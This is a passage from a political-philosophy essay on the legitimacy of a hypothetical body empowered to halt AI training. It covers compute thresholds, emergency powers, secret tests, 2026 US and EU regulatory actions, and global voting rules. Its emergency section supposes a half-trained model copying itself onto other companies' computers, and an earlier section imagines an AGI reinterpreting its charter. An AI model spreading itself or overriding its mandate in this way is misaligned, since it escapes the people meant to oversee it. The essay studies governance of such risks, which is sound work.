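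If the AGI is an agent with goals of its own, the laboratories have a new master that nobody can overrule. Even if its goal is to apply the charter, the charter will not settle every case, so the AGI will have to interpret it. Hobbes warned that a clever interpreter can give a law a meaning its author never intended, "by which means the interpreter becomes the legislator". An AGI that decided what counted as a dangerous model would be writing the rule as much as applying it. If the system only checks for a valid certificate and is too simple to count as an agent, it has no will to fear. But another body must then run the tests and issue the certificates, and that body can refuse them.

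The laboratories would also have to know that the system does what the actor says it does. The actor might let them inspect a copy, but they would need evidence that the copy matched the system that controls the switch. Forethought expects future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, to make such checks possible in principle. Until the laboratories can carry them out, they have only the actor's promise that an automated charter will work as described.

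Forethought's use of "lock-in" obscures a distinction republicans care about, between rulers who cannot change a society and rulers who could but never will. It counts both as lock-in and regards the second as central. The distinction makes no difference to predicting the future, since a ruler who will never change course is as predictable as a machine that cannot. But Pettit and Lovett would say that such a ruler's subjects remain dominated, however many centuries this lasts, because it depends on the ruler's settled character.

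One of Forethought's examples falls between the two. Forethought suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own minds, so that a zealot could choose to have an unshakeable belief. Suppose the actor's director had made herself unable to want to breach the charter. She would still be physically able to press the switch. Republicans usually ask what would happen if a power-holder changed its mind, but she could not change hers about the charter. If the change to her mind is irreversible, it seems right to treat it as an incapacity, like a lock she could not open. It would protect the laboratories only while she held the office, so someone would have to make sure that her successors underwent the same treatment.

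### Binding oneself or binding successors

The social theorist Jon Elster once treated constitutions as devices by which societies bind themselves, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that the people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations. He also doubted that a society could bind itself as Ulysses did, because it has nobody outside it to enforce the constraint. Ulysses could rely on his crew to ignore his pleas because he had stopped their ears with wax.

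Elster's doubt about motives applies to the halting actor too. An organisation has factions, and a charter may appeal most to leaders who expect to lose control of the organisation soon and want to bind their successors. It makes little difference to the laboratories whether the charter binds the present leaders or later ones, since a hostile new director is exactly the person they need it to restrain. But the charter is likely to be shorter-lived if the present leaders adopted it to defeat their rivals, because the rivals will want to reverse it when they take over.

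Elster's doubt about the crew is less damaging here than it is for a society, because the halting actor is one organisation among many. The five parties could hold the actor to its rules as long as it needs them. Elster's objection regains its full force if the actor becomes so powerful that it needs nobody, because then, like a whole society, it would have no one outside it to hold it to its word.

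### How AI companies have treated their own rules

Several AI companies have published rules about when they will hold back their own models. Like the version of the actor that publishes its rules, these companies wrote their rules themselves and can rewrite them, but they have much less power because they cannot halt anyone else's work.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules, called the Preparedness Framework, to say that the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The revision also removed persuasion, such as using AI to change people's political beliefs, from the risks the framework tracks.

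Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company released the first model to which it applied that standard. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

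The people who could have stopped these changes nearly all belonged to the companies. At Anthropic, the board approved policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors but had only a right to be consulted on amendments. At OpenAI, an internal group advised on the framework, the company's leaders made the decisions, and a board committee oversaw them. Users, rival laboratories and people exposed to the risks had no vote or veto. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes it harder for them to ignore their rules. They can still change those rules if they publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days.

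Companies need to be able to amend their rules to correct early mistakes, and both companies made their changes openly, so it would be unfair to treat every revision as a broken promise. Both cited pressure from competitors, a reason that applies poorly to the halting actor because it could stop any competitor. But a government might ask it to spare a favoured project, or a frightened public might demand a halt that its charter did not allow. The companies' record shows that a company can abandon a published rule when keeping it becomes difficult and no one else can enforce it.

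Publishing the old texts had some effect, because critics could compare them with the new ones and say exactly what had been removed, and the companies had to explain themselves. This is how a public rule begins to raise the chance that others will act in the five-party example. But the critics had no sanctions to coordinate, so they got only explanations.

The actor has published its charter but has not bound itself. On Lovett's account, the charter reduces domination only to the extent that outsiders can penalize the actor for breaching it or amending it to suit itself. On Pettit's account, the charter gives the laboratories no control. A laboratory that plans a year's work around Article 2 is relying on the actor's continued willingness to leave it in place.

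## How far can written rules govern a decision to halt AI?

Suppose the charter binds the actor because outsiders or a machine would stop any breach. The laboratory would still worry about the charter's text. Somebody has to interpret its words and update its numbers, and it makes no provision for emergencies. Each of these gaps leaves the actor some discretion.

### Fuller's eight principles

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told a story about a king who tries to give his subjects laws and fails in eight ways. Each failure violates a principle of legality. Fuller thought that a ruler who completely failed to meet any one of these principles would have no legal system, while partial failures would make the system worse.

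| Principle | What it requires | How the charter does |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Rules, not just one-off orders | Met, since Articles 1 to 3 apply to everyone |
| Publicity | People can find out what the rules are | Met while the tests stay public |
| Prospectivity | Rules apply only to later conduct | Unclear for runs already under way |
| Clarity | People can tell what the rules require | Met for the number, less so for "training run" |
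| Consistency | Rules do not contradict one another | Met, though a test could conflict with national law |
| Possibility | People are able to comply | Depends on the tests |
| Constancy | Rules do not change too often | Depends on the use of Article 4 |
| Congruence | Officials act as the rules say | Met by assumption, since the charter binds |

The gap in prospectivity is easy to close. A large training run takes weeks or months, and if the threshold were lowered partway through, a laboratory could be breaking a rule that did not exist when it started. One sentence exempting runs already under way would prevent this.

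Clarity is harder to achieve. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and a month later trains it further with another 6 × 10^24. This could count as one run above the threshold or two runs below it. The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model. The charter has no rule for this case, so the actor's engineers would have to decide how to count the runs.

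The principle of possibility rules out tests that nobody can pass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). If that is right, a test that demanded perfect resistance would amount to a ban, even if it were presented as a safety standard.

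Article 1 raises a further difficulty because it requires a certificate before the run, when the model does not yet exist and cannot be tested. The engineers can check the laboratory's security, read its plans and test smaller models built in the same way, but they have to predict what the new model will be able to do. "Passing the published tests" therefore involves more judgment than the phrase suggests.

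Fuller doubted that rules suit every public task. He thought American regulators had struggled to find clear standards for awarding television channels because they had to compare rival applicants. Certificates for training runs are better suited to rules, since giving one laboratory a certificate does not prevent another from getting one.

None of the eight principles concerns who writes the rules, so they fit Lovett's account much better than Pettit's.

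### A threshold that goes out of date

Constancy causes the most trouble, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continues, the computation needed after *t* months to match a run of 10^25 operations today is

10^25 × 2^(−*t*/8).

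After two years the amount needed has halved three times, so a run of 1.25 × 10^24 operations, one eighth of the threshold, achieves the same result, and Article 1 would not apply to it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a newer, slightly faster estimate of roughly 3.5 times a year, which means the compute needed halves about every six and a half months. This estimate has the advantage of including improvements made after the main training run, and it measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. But part of it rests on only two families of models. The table shows what both rates imply, along with the number of 2023 chips that could complete the run in about a month.

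| Time from now | Matching run if the need halves every 8 months | Matching run at 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 (10,000 chips) | 10^25 (10,000 chips) |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^24 (3,500 chips) | 2.9 × 10^24 (2,900 chips) |
| 2 years | 1.25 × 10^24 (1,250 chips) | 8.2 × 10^23 (820 chips) |
| 5 years | 5.5 × 10^22 (55 chips) | 1.9 × 10^22 (19 chips) |

Progress also makes runs of a fixed size more capable, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats as a separate quantity to measure. At the eight-month rate, a run of 9 × 10^24 operations two years from now, just under the threshold, would be as capable as a run of 7.2 × 10^25 operations today.

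These figures may exaggerate how fast small runs catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from the growth of training runs, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, a developer with 55 chips would gain less from these improvements than the table implies. The threshold would still go out of date, but at a slower rate that nobody could specify exactly.

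The charter could replace the number with a standard, such as "no one may train a dangerously capable model without a certificate". A standard never goes out of date, but a laboratory cannot tell in advance whether it applies. Fuller thought law could be clear without numbers, because it can borrow everyday standards such as good faith, which merchants understand well enough from long experience of dealing with one another. AI developers have no comparable experience of what counts as dangerously capable, so for now the standard would mean whatever the actor took it to mean.

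An actor that could reset the threshold every month could set it just below any training run it disliked, so with frequent amendments the rule would still have a number, but the actor would regain its discretion.

The charter could avoid this with a formula that halves the threshold every eight months, so that everyone could calculate it years ahead. But if the threshold should really fall by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would be almost three times too high after five years, and somebody would need the power to correct it.

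A better compromise would allow one amendment a year, require it to rest on published estimates, and let it change the threshold by no more than a factor of four. That would keep up with either estimate. It would also protect laboratories, because the lowest threshold the actor could set next year would be 2.5 × 10^24. A laboratory planning a run of 2 × 10^24 operations would know it was safe for at least a year, even if the actor came to hate it. The actor would still have some discretion, but people would know its limits in advance.

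Keeping the threshold on target would also widen inspections, since after five years it would cover a run on a few dozen chips.

### Emergencies

A half-trained model could start copying itself to other companies' computers in the third week of a run for which the laboratory holds a valid certificate. If none of the tests covered this, the charter as written would not let the enforced actor stop the run, even though the actor exists to do so.

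John Locke thought that rulers need a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good on these occasions without the law's permission and sometimes against the law. The people judge afterwards whether they used it well. But if the halting actor may set the charter aside whenever it sees an emergency, the charter binds it only when it sees none, and the enforced actor would differ little from a published one.

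The Roman republic had a different solution, in which one official declared the emergency and another gained power from it. In a crisis a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, appointed a dictator for a particular task and for at most six months, after which the power expired automatically. Machiavelli admired the office and thought it safe as long as dictators received their power through public procedures and did not seize it.

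A fifth article of the charter could copy some of this. Since a model can spread in hours, the actor may have to act before anyone reviews its decision, so the article would let it stop any run at once. The halt would lapse after fourteen days unless an independent tribunal saw the evidence and extended it. The actor could not halt the same project again on the same grounds, and it would pay the laboratory's costs if the tribunal found that there had been no emergency. Temporary restraining orders in American federal courts are similar. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within fourteen days.

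The actor could still abuse this article to punish a critic, but only for two weeks. If the laboratory rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a baseless two-week halt would cost the actor about $6.7 million. Without the limit on repeated halts, the actor could stop a project indefinitely by repeating the two-week halt.

For Lovett, the deadline and the tribunal would make the emergency power much less arbitrary. Pettit would want to know who appoints the tribunal and whether the people affected can change the article.

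### Secret tests

Publishing tests and inspection methods can also be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain some of the instructions for building one. Developers can train a model on published questions until it passes without becoming any safer, and anyone hiding a data centre could use the inspectors' manual to avoid detection.

Schools deal with a milder version of this problem by publishing the syllabus and marking scheme but not the questions. The charter could likewise publish what each test measures and the passing score but keep the questions secret. A laboratory would then know the rule that applied to it. If it suspected cheating, experts with security clearance could check the questions and marking on its behalf.

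Secrecy weakens enforcement by outside parties. In the earlier example, the bank and the power company resisted a wrongful refusal together because both could see that the project had passed. If the results are secret, neither knows whether the laboratory or the actor is lying, and each has less reason to expect the other to act. A panel of cleared experts could restore some of this confidence by announcing only whether the project passed, if all the outside parties trusted the panel and knew that the others did too.

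These arrangements hide evidence and leave the rule public. The American government has gone further and kept the rule itself secret.

### The order that withdrew two models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

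Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts. Anthropic complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak of Fable. It said the jailbreak revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replied that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. With a published standard, both sides would have known what they had to show, though the standard would not have settled who was right about the jailbreak.

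The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip equipment going to China, but never so broadly.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the order doubtful. One regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. The user never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The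 government could argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies, but the regulations do not treat a merely potential disclosure as an export.

A company has few ways to raise such points in court. American judges can normally set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", in a legal sense close to "unreasonable". But Congress exempted export controls from that review, and from the usual duty to consult the public before making rules, in section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code. Challengers can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

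The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rather than the courts, ended the ban. On 26 June he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counted this reversal as part of a run of "flip-flopping". The ban had lasted eighteen days, four more than the invented emergency article would allow without a tribunal. The department that imposed the ban also decided when Anthropic had done enough, and no public standard governed either decision.

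The order also affected companies it was not addressed to. On the day Lutnick eased the ban, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request. It reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. That put it in much the same position as Pettit's worker, who speaks only because the employer allows it.

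### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that appeared to rule out licensing. It directed officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered", and developers could voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

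Officials showed the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it, so companies that were not there could not read it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were in the room. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the reviews.

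In September a group of AI policy advocates urged the president to release the text of the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts. The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the text, the names of those involved and the legal authority behind it. As Allen wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products without oversight from Congress or the public.

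On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, arguing that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the seven-page framework, 28 records identifying the trusted partners who may use a covered model early, and a draft executive order that the government cites on its legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists questions that outsiders still could not answer in October, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

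There seems to be little reason to keep all of this secret. Publishing hacking tests could help attackers, and a list of partners may reveal confidential business relationships. But a definition of "state-of-the-art" or a description of how a company can appeal would help an attacker very little.

Even if officials follow all seven pages of the framework faithfully, it closely resembles Lovett's case of a secret manual. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, raises the possibility that an administration could secretly make its own party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the opposing party's, but does not claim that this has happened. In republican theory, the power is arbitrary simply because nothing public would prevent this.

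### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act is a public statute. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

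The Act does not rely entirely on computation thresholds, which can become outdated. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A provider whose model is above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, using listed criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. It could therefore still designate a model that matched today's best with an eighth of the computation, but the provider could not be sure in advance whether it would.

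Some of the wording is vague too. The Commission can demand measures against a risk when an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", which leaves it to decide when a concern meets that standard. Other bodies limit the Commission's discretion. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change to the threshold. The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase its fines. But going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company might win its case long after the model has lost its commercial value.

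The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can keep a finished model from European customers but cannot stop a laboratory from training it.

### Approval first or a court first

American lawmakers have proposed setting out federal powers over AI in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the administration already does.

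A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026 takes the opposite approach. The Next Web reported that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

The two proposals differ in what happens before a decision is made. If the evidence about a model is mixed and will take three months to settle, prior approval keeps the model off the market for those months, and an official who wants to hurt the developer can do so by working slowly. If the government must first go to court, the model is on sale for those months, and people are exposed to any danger it poses. Prior approval therefore needs deadlines and published criteria, or officials gain discretion through delay. A rule that puts the court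 first must let the court issue an interim order quickly, or the rule will fail in the emergencies it is meant for.

"Imminent catastrophic risk" is hardly more precise than "dangerous". But a judge who gains nothing from blocking the model would interpret the phrase after hearing both sides, and would normally have to give reasons.

| Power | Public text | Who interprets it | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
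| Commerce letter of June 2026 | The export statute and regulations; the letter only after Bloomberg published it | The Commerce Department | The president and Congress; courts on narrow grounds |
| Federal testing framework | The executive order, but not the framework or its test | The NSA director and other officials | The president and Congress; the order gives developers nothing to enforce |
| AI Act | The statute, its thresholds and the Commission's guidelines | The Commission | The EU's courts; Parliament and the member states by changing the law |
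| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The bill | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Congress; courts unless the final law limits review |
| Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | The leaked draft | A court | Higher courts; Congress |

On Lovett's account, the June letter exercised highly arbitrary power, since the statute set the power's outer limits but no known rule governed when Commerce used it. The framework might constrain officials in private, but it is not common knowledge, so their power remains arbitrary. The Commission's power is much less arbitrary, though words like "serious" leave it some discretion. Of the two proposals, Anthropic's would constrain the government more tightly, but the MONITOR Act could come close if its criteria were precise and courts enforced them.

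Pettit would ask how much citizens control each power. Americans elect the president and Congress, but they can hardly contest a framework they are not allowed to read. European citizens have a better claim to control the Commission, because a parliament they elect can amend the Act and their courts can overrule the Commission's decisions. Pettit would judge the two proposals partly by how much the developers themselves dominate the people they endanger, since a bill that makes it hard for the government to act protects only the developers.

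No actor here has sole power to halt AI. The June order withdrew two of Anthropic's models, while its other models and all its rivals' stayed available. The federal framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and the MONITOR Act would control release. Neither Washington nor Brussels can stop a training run in China. When Commerce cut off Fable, its users could switch to a competitor that evening. If one actor alone could halt AI, a laboratory whose training run it stopped could not finish the run elsewhere, so every gap in that actor's charter would matter more than the same gap in these laws.

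## Could everyone affected control the halting actor?

Americans and Europeans have at least some say over the officials in Washington and Brussels who can restrict AI models. The halting actor could stop a training run in any country, so Pettit's control account requires people in every country to share equally in controlling it. There is no world election, so the obvious way for people to exercise this control is through their governments.

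### Control through governments

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, assumes that the world will remain divided into separate states. He argues that people in such a world are free only if they control their own state and no outside body dominates it. When citizens control their state, its laws and treaties count as theirs. But if a stronger state, a multinational company or an international agency can dictate to their government, the citizens lose control too, because the government imposes the outsider's will on them.

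Suppose Kenyans elect a party that promises to train a national medical model, and the halting actor forbids it. Their government has to drop a project they voted for, so their votes decide less than before. Pettit distinguishes this from a limit that a state accepts by treaty. If Kenya had helped write the actor's charter and could help change it, the government would be applying a rule that Kenyans had shared in making. Pettit's *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010) raises the same problem about existing international agencies, which can dominate the states they regulate much as states can dominate their citizens.

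A people needs this protection only for its "sovereign liberties", the choices that all peoples can exercise at the same time. These are the counterpart of an individual's basic liberties. They do not include attacking other countries, exhausting shared fishing stocks or adding to harmful climate change. Training a frontier model is also excluded if it endangers people abroad, but if the training is safe, it is more like a country's choice of how to run its universities.

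Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test" for whether a people has enough protection. The representatives of different countries should be able to deal with one another plainly, so that none has to plead and none can give orders. A delegate from a small country might call the charter's threshold absurd while a laboratory at home waits for a certificate. Under the enforced actor, she could speak without fear for the certificate, but the actor could ignore her. The controlled actor would have to give her country a share in the decision.

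It is hard to say how large that share should be. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have more than 100,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. The 97 smallest members, with far fewer than a tenth of the world's people, could outvote the rest. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together have more than a third of them, and a small nation might lose every vote.

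Pettit wants peoples to deal with one another as equals, but he also wants each person to have an equal share of control. No voting rule can achieve both when countries differ so much in population. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control cannot prevent domination by a government without controversial judgments about freedom and equality. Pettit says his theory avoids such judgments, but choosing between treating countries equally and treating people equally looks like one.

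### People whose governments do not answer to them

The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates how democratic countries are, counted 72 per cent of the world's population as living in autocracies in 2024. The figure includes India, where ruling parties have lost national elections, but would still be more than half without it. When an autocrat's delegate votes on the charter, the vote gives a share of control to the autocrat but not to the people he rules.

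In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit focused mainly on states that represent their people. He wanted these states to be free of outside domination and to help less fortunate peoples reach the same position. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges his view that only representative states have a valid claim against outside domination.

Citizens of autocracies would not control the halting actor, whether or not their governments had a vote. If other governments excluded autocracies from the vote, these citizens would live under an actor that only foreigners controlled. If autocracies took part, their rulers could use the vote against their own people. For example, a dictator might support wider inspections for chips because they would give him an excuse to search his critics' homes.

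Pettit accepts that many governments only pretend to speak for their people. He thinks the pretence still makes them easier to argue with, because a state that openly ignores the ideal of speaking for its people loses influence over others. Shame might improve a dictator's vote, but it would not give his subjects a way to change it. Pettit also wants other states to protect people from oppressive governments when doing so isn't too burdensome. He wants them to act jointly, since a single rescuer could make the people it helps depend on its goodwill. A halting actor that appointed itself the guardian of people living under dictators would be a single rescuer.

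Other organisations might speak for them. Pettit's *International Representation by State-independent Bodies* considers the role of bodies such as trade unions, cities and religious groups in international organisations. A researchers' union could speak for a scientist whose government would not. But she would control the union only if she could help to vote out its leaders, and a dictator who bans opposition parties is unlikely to let her do that.

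The charter could still leave the citizens of an autocracy less exposed to their ruler's power, though they had no part in making the rule that limits it. Article 3 applies to governments too, so the ruler could not train a powerful model to use against them unless it passed the same tests as everyone else's.

### Approving the charter once

Every government might approve the charter at a single conference, with no way for anyone to revoke the approval afterwards. The actor could then claim to have the whole world's permission.

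Andrea also restricted her own choices in advance when she gave Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard. But she can get the key back a day after asking for it, whereas the governments would never get their power back by asking.

In his 2019 chapter, Pettit considers two ways people might consent to a government when it first takes power over them. They could agree unanimously to each thing it does, but then everyone would have a veto and hardly anything would pass. Or they could agree once to an arrangement for making decisions, as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all proposed. Hobbes thought the people could then hand over their power to a monarch or a committee. Locke thought a majority could take it back by rising up, and Rousseau thought they should never hand it over. The irrevocable charter follows Hobbes. Pettit objects that people can agree to an arrangement and still be dominated within it,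 as was the foreigner who accepted slavery in order to live in Rome.

Pettit can allow that a state endorses a limit by joining a treaty and still reject the irrevocable charter, because a state can later stop endorsing the limit. A government that came to think the threshold mistaken, and could neither leave nor seek an amendment, would be living under a rule that only its predecessors had endorsed. Half the people in the world are under about 31, so thirty years after the conference roughly half of those alive would have been born after it.

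A person can make an irrevocable decision without giving up control. Andrea cannot have the key during the twenty-four hours, and Ulysses cannot get free until his ship has passed the Sirens. Both remain in control because they chose the restriction and it ends. If the governments authorised the actor for five years and could not cancel early, their position would be closer to Andrea's than to the slave's, as long as they could refuse to renew.

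### Would a power to revoke defeat the halt?

A halt that people can call off may fail when it is most needed, for instance when a government thinks it could overtake its rivals by resuming training. How serious this problem is depends on who can call off the halt and how quickly.

If each government could withdraw alone, the halt would probably not last. Suppose only ten countries could host a dangerous run, and each has a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are still taking part after ten years is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Each withdrawal could also make others more likely, because the remaining countries would be more afraid of falling behind.

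Pettit's account does not require that each country have a right to withdraw from the halt on its own. Andrea's drinking is mainly her own business, but a country that resumed dangerous training would put everyone else at risk. Like citizens, countries can reasonably ask only for an equal share in deciding together whether the halt continues.

Letting people amend the charter but not abolish it would not avoid the problem. If they could raise the threshold without limit, they could end the halt by setting it at 10^40 operations, far beyond any run anyone could carry out.

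Delay is more promising. A day's notice works for Andrea because her craving lasts an evening. In Pettit's passport example, a week is long enough for the impulse to travel to pass. A rival's breakthrough or a stock market boom might tempt governments for months, so they would need a delay of perhaps a year. Limiting changes in the threshold to a factor of four a year would have a similar effect. People determined to end the halt could still raise the threshold about a thousandfold in five years, but not during a single boom.

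If most people are wrong about the danger and keep wanting to resume training for decades, no delay will help. An actor that ignored their votes might then save their lives, but it would still dominate them. Governments can lift a needless halt later but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to make revocation slow, but it doesn't justify making it impossible, since evidence might also show that the danger had passed.

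Under fixed terms, the actor's power ends unless people choose to continue it. But because everyone knows the end date, laboratories could stockpile chips and begin their runs as soon as the term ended, and the actor might loosen its tests shortly before a renewal vote to please the governments it needed. Longer terms would make this happen less often, but people would also wait longer for their next chance to decide.

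The voting rule matters as well. If all 193 members of the United Nations had one vote each and nobody abstained, these numbers would decide the outcome:

| Rule | Votes needed to end the halt | Votes needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| It continues unless two-thirds revoke it | 129 | 65 |
| It lapses unless two-thirds renew it | 65 | 129 |
| A simple majority decides | 97 | 97 |

If revocation requires a two-thirds vote, just over a third of governments can keep everyone under a halt that the rest want to end. If renewal requires two-thirds, a minority of the same size can expose everyone to a danger that the rest want to prevent. A simple majority treats the two sides alike, so it fits best with equal shares of control. People who think a catastrophe would be much worse than a needless halt may want to make a halt harder to end, but they need to persuade others to accept that rule.

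Whatever the rule, the vote gives people control only if outside sanctions or something else would make the actor obey it.

### A laboratory and a patient

Suppose governments do control the charter in this way, and the actor orders a laboratory in Seoul to stop a run because the project failed a test. On Pettit's tough-luck test, the researchers can regard the order as bad luck, even if one of the actor's engineers disliked them, as long as the system gave them an equal share of control and would have stopped any other laboratory with the same result.

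How the test got into the charter would matter, though. Pettit says that a committee's members might bargain for whatever suits the people they represent, or they might have to defend their proposals with reasons that everyone regards as relevant. Governments bargain a great deal. If a large country promised aid to a dozen others for supporting a test it expected only Korean models to fail, the researchers could blame a hostile will even though the count was fair. In his 2016 article, Pettit therefore wants international organisations to keep to standards that all their members can recognise. Governments could probably agree that models should not help people make biological weapons, but they would find it harder to identify a shared standard behind a test of whether models respect national traditions.

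Whether a halt order is tough luck or a sign of domination can also depend on the researchers' own government. South Koreans can vote out leaders who failed to defend the laboratory. If the same test stopped a laboratory in a dictatorship, its researchers would have had no share in the decision, and they might reasonably suspect that their ruler had supported the test to get rid of them.

Pettit thinks that people who object to the decisions of a legitimate system of power should contest them only within the system. He counts civil disobedience as doing so, because protesters who openly break a law and accept the punishment are not rejecting the system itself. But a laboratory that protested by finishing a dangerous run would create the danger the rule was meant to prevent. Its staff would do better to break some other law, which Pettit also allows, for example by blocking the road outside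 the inspectors' office.

A patient who hoped the halted project would lead to a cure will probably suspect that nobody thought about people with her disease, rather than that anyone stopped the project out of hostility to them. The tough-luck test covers this complaint because Pettit asks whether people have reason to see an indifferent or hostile will behind a decision.

Control through governments makes such indifference more likely. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 sufferers worldwide but only ten in a country of ten million. No single government has much reason to raise their case, even though all 8,000 together might be numerous enough to be heard. A laboratory that employs thousands of people in one country will find it much easier to get its government's attention.

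The patient could regard the halt as tough luck if the governments had to consider the harm of delaying treatments and would still have set the same threshold. If they ignored that harm, she could complain of neglect, but not of domination unless the actor could also switch off models her doctors were already using to treat her.

### Could the world's people dominate one person?

A people given enough control over the actor might become strong enough to dominate each of its own members, which is the danger Simpson described. Niko Kolodny raised the same objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023).

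Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master could harm him alone, but any two could together. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave clearly depends on their continued refusal. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated even if all three are kind, because he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them, and republicans do not regard a master's kindness as a safeguard.

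One could object that no kind master has power over the slave, since nothing would happen if just one of them turned against him. Simpson answers that people can have a power together that none of them has alone. Holidaymakers on a beach can form a human chain to rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. Citizens have the same kind of joint power to resist a government, and Pettit's theory depends on it, because if joint power did not count, the people could not restrain the state. But if it does count, the kind masters have it over the slave, and any person's neighbours have it over that person. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible and that people must rely partly on one another's civic virtue.

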